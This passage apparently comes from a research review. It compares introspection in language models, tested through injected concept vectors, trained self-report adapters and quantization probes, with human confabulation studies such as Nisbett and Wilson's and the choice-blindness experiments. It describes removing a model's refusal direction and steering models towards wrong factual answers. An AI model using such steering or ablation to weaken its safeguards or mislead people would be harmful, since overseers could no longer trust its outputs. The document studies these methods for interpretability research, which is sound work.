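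This arrangement is also evidence against a simple yes-bias. If a vector worked by pointing towards "yes", the opposite vector should point towards "no". Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led Gemma to report an injection. For pairs of concepts that it usually missed, this happened in 3.2%.

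In this circuit, an injection goes undetected when it doesn't reduce the gates' activity enough. The gates stayed more active for concepts with low detection rates, such as "monuments". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which explains why Gemma can often name the concept when given a prefill, even after denying the injection.

### Where the habit of saying no comes from

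Gemma's base model reports an injection about equally often with and without one, and its gates barely respond to injections. The default "no" and the ability to override it must therefore develop largely in post-training. To find out when, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released a copy from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had many false positives and could not tell injected trials from ordinary ones. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair over the rejected one. After DPO, the model for the first time had almost no false positives and a moderate detection rate.

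The researchers also ran their own versions of this training. The score below is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a negative score means the model reported injections more often when there were none.

| Training | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official copy after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official copy after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs, starting from the fine-tuned copy | +14.4 |
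| The same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

The contrast between better and worse answers appears to be essential, since the preferred answers alone did not help. The subject of the training data mattered much less. Detection persisted when the researchers removed any one subject area, and training on any single area produced some detection. OLMo therefore doesn't seem to have learned the skill from examples about introspection, but it is unclear why learning to prefer better answers produces it.

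The same training stages affected OLMo's reports of noise differently. Fornasiere and colleagues found that OLMo began to detect noise after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training may be necessary for detecting injected concepts but not for detecting every kind of change. In both cases, preference training raised the amount of evidence OLMo needed before saying yes.

Text can also lead a model to report a state it doesn't have. When Macar and colleagues asked Gemma to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, it reported injections that had not occurred. It did the same when the prompt presented the test as a conversation between two characters, Alice and Bob. It had no false positives in the ordinary assistant format. In the other two formats, Gemma probably wrote what suited the story, since an AI with an injected thought makes a more interesting story than an AI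 without one.

### Removing the restraint

If post-training teaches a model to deny having thoughts, weakening its tendency to refuse should increase its reports. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a model refuses a request. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, the detection rate at an injection strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%. The share of trials on which it both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

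The formula for sensitivity helps to show what changed. After the removal,

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) ≈ 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.80

If Gemma already had this sensitivity before the removal, when it detected 10.8% of injections, its false positive rate would have been about 0.1%. That would look like zero unless the researchers ran thousands of control trials. The results are therefore consistent with the removal greatly lowering Gemma's threshold for saying yes without changing its evidence, as suppression predicts.

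The gates behaved in much the same way after the researchers removed the refusal direction, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism. At least two things seem to restrain reports: a default "no" that an injection can switch off, and a broader tendency against reporting that it can't.

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to add to the activations on every trial, whether or not they had injected a concept. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. At the best layer, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct identification by 54.7 points, still with no false positives. A single vector can't store a list of concepts, and because it is the same on every trial, it can't indicate whether a concept was injected. The rest of the model must already distinguish trials with an injection from those without. The researchers think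 the vector mainly makes Gemma more assertive when there is something to report.

### What a model can put into words

A model can suppress a report of an internal state only if that state could, in principle, reach the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that most of a model's processing may not be in a form it can report. In this July 2026 research, Anthropic used the Jacobian lens to find the J-space, the states that make a model likely to say particular words.

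In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five when asked to count and "introspect deeply". At intermediate layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. These layers represented the model's progress in a form that it could have put into words.

Most features in the model's activations lie outside the J-space. Models also represent details such as a word's part of speech or the length of a line in characters. When researchers suppress the J-space, models can still parse text and write fluently, but complex reasoning suffers more. This suggests models can report some intermediate steps of deliberate reasoning but little of their automatic processing.

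The researchers selected J-space states for their effect on what the model says, so concluding from the lens alone that these states are reportable would be circular. The finding that the model also uses them to reason is more informative. The lens is also incomplete because its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

If this picture is right, it could explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds. The results of the paths that estimate the sum and work out the last digit may never take a form the model can put into words, while the method taught in schools is easy to describe. This could be tested by checking whether the paths' intermediate results appear in the J-space. Quantization could be similar. Rounding errors change the activations in ways that a probe can recognise, but nothing in ordinary training connects those changes with the words "4-bit".

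The J-space also changes in the last few layers, where the lens stops showing abstract concepts and mostly shows the word the model is about to write. This might explain why the "yes" fades in Qwen. The middle layers may contain several things the model could say, and the last layers may select the one that best fits an assistant's usual reply. In that case, the "yes" would not be a conclusion that a separate mechanism conceals.

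### Training models to report injections

If a model has an internal signal but no way to report it, training should be able to supply one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report whether someone had injected a concept and to name it. They trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on 500 concepts and tested the models on 121 others. They injected each concept's vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

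The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the new concepts, up from 7.9% before training, and correctly named 71.2%. It had no false positives on trials without an injection. The method worked less well on Llama 3 8B, which reached only 43.3%.

The models had clearly learned more than a list of the training concepts, but the type of vector also mattered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had made their training vectors by subtracting average activations, much as Lindsey did. They then tested Gemma 2 9B on concept vectors made by ten other methods, all scaled to the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle.

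| How the researchers made the vector | Similarity to the training method | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Gemma had learned to recognise vectors similar to those in its training, not interventions in general. The failure on random directions is less informative than it looks, because an eighth of the training examples contained random vectors that the researchers wanted the models to reject. The principal components are a fairer test because the researchers derived them from concepts.

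Vectors for different concepts turned gradually towards a shared direction as they passed through Gemma's layers. Their average similarity to it rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer. The untrained model transformed the vectors similarly, but the resulting directions did not trigger a report in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing process towards the report, as the missing-readout explanation would predict.

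### Training models to report their preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained a different kind of report. They first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini new preferences by training them on the choices of 100 imaginary people. One was Macbeth, who was choosing a flat. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each person chose the option with the higher score:

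score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here the x values describe the option, and the weights w set how much each attribute matters. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They gave the models only the choices, not the weights.

The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate the weights the models actually used. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state their weights. The correlation between the stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, without the trained preferences, stated weights that barely correlated with the trained models' actual weights, so common sense could not explain the result.

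Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on the correct weights for half of the people and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, so the stated weights now accounted for more than half of the variation in the actual weights, up from between a quarter and a third. Memorizing the weights from training would not have helped, because the test used different people. According to the researchers, the training also improved reports of preferences that the models already had.

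This still may not be introspection, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether it is. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught the models to choose low ceilings and, separately, to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them. The description would then be accurate without depending on the weights behind any particular choice. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, as Macar and colleagues explain. To rule it out, researchers could alter the internal state that drives a choice and check whether the stated weights change with it.

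### An adapter that names the bit-width

Before training, the models that Izawa and colleagues tested could not correctly report whether they were running on quantized weights, although linear probes distinguished the versions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a single adapter for each model, shared by its 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Every version received the same prompts, so only its internal state could indicate the right answer. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and later reached 100%, including on question wordings absent from the training data.

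This is strong evidence that a readout had been missing. But the adapter was trained on a single quantization method, GPTQ, with one step size for every group of 128 weights. It failed on two other methods, where it classified every 8-bit model as 16-bit. Even within GPTQ, accuracy fell steeply when the group size changed. Adding a second method to the training didn't solve the problem.

The models' answers to related questions were also inconsistent. After training, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions more often reported that they were quantized or that something was abnormal, but so did the unmodified 16-bit versions. The adapter had linked certain activation patterns to the labels "16-bit", "8-bit" and "4-bit", but not reliably to what those labels mean.

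Training didn't do the same for text. Izawa and colleagues trained 16-bit models to identify which version had written a single response, and accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38%. When the models could compare responses from all three versions, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. Apparently, a single response contains almost no sign of which version wrote it, but severe damage is noticeable when the models can compare the response with an undamaged one.

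### Introspection or a lookup

A lookup maps a known signature in the activations to a fixed label. Its reports can be accurate and depend on the internal state, but it has no label for an unfamiliar signature. Training can turn a difficult test of introspection into an easy test of pattern recognition by teaching the model such a lookup. Morris and Plunkett regard detecting an injected concept as the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. Training a model to answer "yes" whenever it receives such a vector creates that connection.

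Generalization beyond the training examples is therefore more informative than accuracy. Izawa and colleagues' adapter is close to a pure lookup. The models in *Steering Awareness* handled new concepts but only familiar types of vector, so they learned something like a lookup for a family of changes. Macar and colleagues' constant vector is the best evidence of an ability that existed before training, because the vector could add so little information.

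Singh and colleagues suggest that a model that monitored its own state might also use the information for other purposes. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this by steering models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The models they had trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer more often than the original models did. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% after training. Part of the increase arose because strong steering often made the untrained models produce garbled text, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer. But there was no sign that being able to report steering helped a model resist it.

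### Matching the explanations to the failures

| Failure | Best-supported explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a secret choice that the model never made | No signal, then a default | Every run had the same internal state before the answer |
| Failing to recognise quantization from a single response | Almost no signal | Probes and trained models both did little better than chance |
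| Failing to report the model's own bit-width | No readout | Probes succeeded, and so did a trained adapter |
| Denying an injected concept | Suppression in some models | Middle layers favoured "yes", and removing the refusal direction restored many reports |
| Naming "apple" after another injection | Mostly a default | The same guess followed many different concepts |
| Describing addition by the school method | A default, perhaps because of a missing readout | The explanation matched textbooks and not the traced computation |

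Some denials of an injection should not be classed as suppression. Ferrara's models missed alterations that probes on two of them could detect, which suggests that the models lacked a way to read out that information. However, the model that lost confidence may have had part of a signal that it suppressed in its answer.

It is also unclear why Claude Opus 4.1 missed about 80% of injections. Lindsey's results don't show whether those injections left the middle layers unchanged or moved them towards a "yes" that later layers reversed. Someone with access to the model could test this by applying the logit lens to the missed trials and then removing the refusal direction. If Claude's misses resemble Gemma's, removing that direction should turn many of them into correct reports with few extra false positives.

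## Invented reasons in human choice experiments, and how models compare

Psychologists studied invented reasons long before anyone could inject a concept into a language model. They can't trace the computation behind a person's choice, but they can set up an experiment so that they know one cause of the choice, or secretly change the record of what the person chose. Then they ask the person to explain the choice and compare the explanation with what they know.

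### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

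The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence choices with the garments' smell. They suggest that people may have looked around before deciding, as shoppers do, which would favour the items they saw last.

The result shows that position influenced the group, but not which people it influenced. The same difficulty arises in another of the experiments, in which Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the word pairs doubled the rate of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. But about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway, so any one of them could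 have been right about their reason.

When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that they had probably had an effect. For each target word, the researchers compared the number of students who reported an influence with an estimate of how many the word pair had really influenced:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence / (cued students who gave the target − uncued students who gave it)

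The ratio of students who said a word pair had influenced them to students it had really influenced ranged from 0 to 244%. At 244%, about 24 students would report an influence for every 10 who were influenced. The students seem to have been guessing which word pairs had worked, and some of their guesses were wrong.

People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Of the students who had read the description, 86% said it had increased the impact.

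Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. This would normally make the results less convincing, but their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Reasons that an observer could give

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, not by remembering what caused it. For example, the knit of a stocking seems a more plausible reason to like it than its place on a table. People base these judgments on the explicit rules of their culture, its unspoken assumptions, their own experience of what goes together, or a similarity in meaning between a cause and its supposed effect. Such an explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

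If this theory is right, an observer who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same explanation as the person in it. Nisbett and Wilson report such comparisons for several experiments, though not for the stocking experiment. In the most detailed one, by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a woman's long application to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her.

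Participants then judged how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. They also estimated how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers estimated the same effects without reading the application. The researchers compared the two groups' average estimates with each other and with the facts' actual effects.

| Judgement | Correlation between participants' and observers' estimates | Correlation between participants' estimates and actual effects |
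|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, a trait that people widely associate with a good academic record. Observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that even a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Song and colleagues later proposed a similar standard for language models, requiring privileged access.

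The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one compares only five facts. If we treat the five as a random sample, the 95% interval around 0.11 runs from about −0.86 to 0.90. Critics have also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of this experiment concluded that participants did have some access to their mental processes. Averaging the answers can also hide accurate self-knowledge. If one woman knew that the spilled coffee had put her off and another knew that it had charmed her, both could be right while the average showed no effect.

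The agreement between participants and observers is more impressive because it appeared in all four judgements. It shows that shared theories can explain what people say, but it doesn't rule out that people have another source of information.

### A card trick with photographs

The stocking experiment can't identify an individual whose reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this by changing the outcome of the choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After the person pointed to one, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked for the reasons for the choice. On 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face.

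In 354 swapped trials, people noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. After the experiment, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions and finally explained the trick. Anyone who then said they had noticed something could pick out the photographs they suspected. The researchers counted a swap as a possible detection even if the person also picked photographs that nobody had swapped. Even by this generous count, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps in total.

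People noticed swaps between very dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones, though they noticed more swaps when they could take as long as they liked to choose. Before they learned about the trick, 84% of the people who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed such a swap.

Some of the reasons could not have influenced the choice, because they mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had liked her smile. So an explanation could partly reflect the real choice even when the person hadn't noticed the swap.

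Three raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. People questioned their own motives more often when explaining a swapped choice, but in only 5% of those explanations.

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) looked for subtler differences. The researchers collected 480 explanations from another 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. In one condition, the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, and their explanations averaged 97 words, compared with 20 without encouragement. After excluding detected swaps and unusable recordings, the researchers compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones. They counted words and used latent semantic analysis,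 which places texts in a mathematical space according to their meaning, and again found very few differences.

People's explanations for swapped and unswapped choices may be similar because in both cases they are looking at a face and can say what is attractive about it. "She has nice eyes" may be a sincere and accurate description of the photograph, whatever led to the original choice. The researchers raise a more radical possibility, that people invent their ordinary reasons as well. The comparison shows that an explanation needn't draw on the earlier decision, but it doesn't show that people never remember their reasons.

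People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. They were very confident in rejecting it, and the mistake changed their later preferences. They seem to have judged the face by the movement that led to it.

### Arguing for the opposite opinion

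People may not care much about a choice between two unfamiliar faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism.

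A lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page of the questionnaire. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked them to read three statements aloud and explain their ratings. Two of the three had been reversed, for instance by changing "forbidden" to "permitted". After each statement, the experimenter summed up the apparent opinion, as in "So you do agree that…?"

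Because the rating stayed the same while the statement changed, a rating of r now expressed the opinion that 10 − r would have expressed before. The size of the change was therefore

shift = |10 − 2r|

The researchers left out trials with a rating of 5, which was neutral, because reversing it didn't change it. Reversing a rating of 9 shifted it by 8 points. The reversals that people accepted shifted their ratings by 4.4 points on average.

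Participants corrected 33.8% of reversed principles and 48.6% of reversed issues as they read them. Including people who said afterwards that something had felt wrong raised the totals to 44.4% and 50.0%. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original opinion. Almost nobody realised that the statements had changed. Those who corrected a rating assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

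People were more likely to correct a reversal when their original rating was extreme, but they still accepted 31.4% of reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals.

Some participants may have noticed a reversal and kept quiet to avoid awkwardness, much as some of Wu's models may have detected a false statement about their choice and gone along with it. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling people there was no time limit and nobody would judge their opinions. Marking the wrong end of a scale is also an easy mistake to admit. The researchers doubt that many people hid what they had noticed, because those who hadn't reported a change typically seemed surprised and curious when they learned about the trick.

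Someone can understand both sides of a debate about surveillance and may have felt some sympathy for each, so these arguments are not necessarily confabulations in the same sense as a reason based on the wrong woman's hair colour. The suggestion that they explain the original rating is still false.

### What people can report accurately

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people usually know more than observers about their own sensations, emotions, plans and focus of attention. They call this knowledge of content, and argue that people have little or no access to the processes that produce that content.

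Nisbett and Wilson illustrate the difference with an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to hold two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Less than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said the solution had come to him with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he probably had this image, but not that it was how he solved the problem.

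*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics confuse the decision process with its psychological causes. On this view, introspection should tell people about the process of deciding, but not what caused that process. A shopper might accurately report comparing the sheerness of each pair without knowing that position had made the difference. This objection limits what the experiment shows about introspection, but the shoppers were still wrong when they denied that position had any influence.

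Defenders of verbal reports also object that people are more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when someone later asks them for a general reason. Nisbett and Wilson partly agree. They expect accuracy to fall with time, and they acknowledge that they didn't interrupt people during a decision or train them to observe it. But they would still treat a thought spoken aloud as an intermediate result, like the professor's image of monkeys.

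Recent experiments have also found that people can report fairly accurately how much weight they give to different attributes, such as the price and size of a flat. Researchers estimate the weights from a person's choices and compare them with the weights the person states, as Plunkett and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Nisbett and Wilson knew of similar but weaker evidence from clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. They replied that these professionals had learned explicit rules, which a stockbroker could recite before seeing a single stock. They therefore wanted researchers to test whether people's stated weights predicted their choices better than the weights they would attribute to a colleague.

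The GPT-4o experiment has an unusually strong version of this control because the weights were random, so there was no common rule to recite. Researchers can't easily install random preferences in people, so they have to rule out shared theories in other ways.

When researchers repeated the photograph experiment with guided interviews that helped people recall in detail how they had made a choice, people noticed most of the swaps. The low detection rate in the original experiment therefore isn't a fixed limit. Johansson and colleagues had expected most people to spot the swaps immediately if told to look for them.

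But to notice a swap, people only need to remember which face they chose, not know why they chose it. Nisbett and Wilson would count that memory as content. An interview might also make people more suspicious, so we would need to know how often those interviewed claimed a swap when there hadn't been one. The interviews are good evidence that people can remember more about a choice than they usually report, and weaker evidence that they can observe what caused it.

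### Patients and altered brains

None of these experiments changed a person's brain directly. The closest human cases come from patients, and several of the best-known reports each describe a single patient.

Surgeons have treated some patients with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers can then show a picture to only one half. In a famous case, they showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken's foot and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the snowy scene. When the researchers asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

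This case involves only one patient, but it clearly shows how someone can explain an action without the information that led to it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* traces the idea that ordinary people are often blind to what leads to their decisions to research on split-brain patients. Generalising from patients to everyone else needs care, because Johansson and colleagues point out that patients' confabulations are often so detached from reality that others can easily recognise them as false, whereas an ordinary person's invented reason may sound sensible.

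Electrical stimulation of the brain is closer to injecting a vector. Stimulation repeatedly made one patient turn his head and body as if he were searching for something. He treated the movement as his own and said he was looking for his slippers or had heard a noise. But when a surgeon's electrode moved other patients' hands, they said the surgeon had done it, so people don't always invent a reason for a movement caused from outside. Patients may be more likely to accept a movement as their own if the stimulation also affects the brain activity that normally comes before a voluntary action, but a few cases can't establish this.

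A patient with anosognosia may insist that they can move a paralysed arm. Izawa and colleagues, who named their test of quantized models after the condition, cite evidence that patients' awareness of their deficits can differ between first-person and third-person perspectives, and that watching a video of themselves can improve this awareness in some patients. One of the best-known reports of recovery describes a single patient, who acknowledged her paralysis after seeing herself on video.

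Showing a quantized model its own writing didn't help in the same way, but this doesn't show that models are worse than patients at learning from outside evidence. A video of a paralysed arm makes the problem obvious, while a single response from a quantized model contains almost no evidence of damage. A closer comparison would show a severely damaged model one of its own responses that contained clear errors.

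### People and models compared

The experiments alter different things, which affects what a failure to notice means.

| Case | What the researchers or doctors altered | How often the person or model noticed | Likely source of the invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical stockings | A cause of the choice | Virtually never | Common ideas about what makes stockings good |
| Swapped photographs | The outcome of the choice | On at most 26% of trials | The face in front of the person |
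| Reversed survey answers | The record of an opinion | On 44% to 50% of trials | Familiar arguments for the other side |
| Stimulated movement (one patient) | Brain activity | The patient treated the movement as his own | Ordinary reasons for looking around |
| Word planted in a model's reply | The record of the reply | Typically | A plausible link to the word, when the model accepts it |
| Injected concept | The model's activations | On about 20% of trials at Claude Opus 4.1's best setting | Words the model already favours, such as "apple" |
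| Quantization | The model's weights | No consistent reports | Unknown |

The detection rates don't show whether people or models are better at detection, because the tasks differed. The people in the photograph experiment had no reason to suspect a trick, whereas researchers told Claude to expect an injection on half of the trials. Claude also had to name the right concept, while the people didn't have to explain how the experimenter had swapped the photographs.

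The test with a planted word is closer to the photograph experiment, but the model can reread the earlier sentence and judge whether the word fits. A person holding the wrong photograph has to remember the other face. A human version of the model's test would keep both photographs in view, and people would presumably notice far more of the swaps.

An outside observer shown the wrong photograph could list its attractive features, and one who knew about the survey could supply an argument for surveillance. But an observer who read the conversation with Claude couldn't tell whether a researcher had injected a vector. A model that reports injections correctly, with few false positives, therefore does better than an observer could, which meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness. Singh and colleagues would still ask whether the model had represented its state as a state.

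More detailed questions revealed additional detections in the photograph experiment. Similarly, explaining how models can use their earlier internal states helped Qwen2.5-Coder report injections, but the same explanation led to many false positives in Llama 3.3 70B. A guided interview could also produce false positives in people, so both kinds of experiment need control trials. Asking directly about the true cause may not help at all, since the shoppers denied that position had influenced them even when the interviewer suggested it.

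### Where the parallel with Nisbett and Wilson fails

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection. As they describe it, people have a real mechanism that detects an anomaly in processing, and they then confabulate about its content. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, models often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one.

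The comparison holds for the invented part of the answers. Nisbett and Wilson's participants filled a gap in their knowledge with something already available to them, and the models did the same when they guessed "apple".

But Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers noticed nothing odd influencing them, and denied the true cause when they heard it. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people sometimes can't even report that a mental process has occurred. They don't describe a mechanism that detects anomalies, which people then misidentify.

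The two accounts also describe nearly opposite limits on self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson's participants know what is in their minds, such as a feeling or an image, but not the process that produced it. Lederman and Mahowald's models seem to detect that something has happened to their processing without being able to identify the content. A person like these models might feel that someone had interfered with their thoughts but be unable to say what they were thinking about.

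A wrong guess of "apple" also differs from "I liked the knit" because it doesn't explain anything. The shopper gives a plausible cause for a choice, while the model is asked to identify a concept and answers with a word it tends to produce. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts plausible-sounding reasons, and no commonly held theory makes an apple a plausible content for an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusions to injections and accept that other mechanisms may matter more when a model reports, for example, its preferences.

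Claude's acceptance of a planted word is a closer match, because the model had to explain its own behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.1 said that "bread" came from a short story it had been thinking about, an observer could have invented the same kind of link. But the observer couldn't have known when Claude would accept the word, because the transcript up to that point was the same with and without the injection.

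The split between a judgement and its explanation may exist in people too. Someone can correctly report that they prefer one photograph without knowing why. Researchers should therefore compare participants with observers on three separate questions: what was chosen, whether something went wrong, and what caused the choice. A single introspection score would combine the questions a person answers best with those they answer worst.

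### Models that learned from human explanations

Even a close match between human and model explanations would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Language models learn from text in which people explain their choices, and that text contains many of the causal theories that Nisbett and Wilson describe. A model could learn from product reviews to praise a stocking's knit, without comparing any stockings or making decisions the way a shopper does.

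Errors that models share with people have the same problem. If people's written explanations wrongly leave out the influence of position, a model that learns from them will tend to leave it out too. The model might do this because it can't detect the influence, as Nisbett and Wilson propose for people, or because it has learned that people don't mention such influences.

Singh and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in research on other animals. Some animals behave as though they monitor their own uncertainty, but critics explained this behaviour without assuming that the animals represent their own mental states. To make progress, researchers needed evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour. Human self-reports can also rest on shallow cues. When people judge how well they have learned something, they may seem to examine their memory but base the judgement on how familiar the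 material feels.

According to some philosophical theories, all self-knowledge is partly inferential, and people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's. If so, a model that infers its state from indirect evidence is doing something people also do, and the difference would lie in what evidence each can use. Singh and colleagues criticize the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their internal states.

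Researchers can test these explanations more precisely in models than in people. Nisbett and Wilson could ask each shopper only once, so they couldn't know whether a particular person would have chosen differently if the products had been in another order. Researchers could show a model four identical products and ask which is best and why, then restart it and repeat the question for every other order to find out how much position affected its choice.

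Researchers could then ask the model whether position mattered, and ask a second model to guess the answer from a description of the task. If both denied a real influence, the result would match Nisbett and Wilson's. If the first model reported the influence only on the choices where it existed, and the second model couldn't predict which those were, the first would have information about its choice that the second lacked. To test whether that information came from the decision itself, researchers could alter the activations that carry the effect of position and see whether the model's explanation changed with them.
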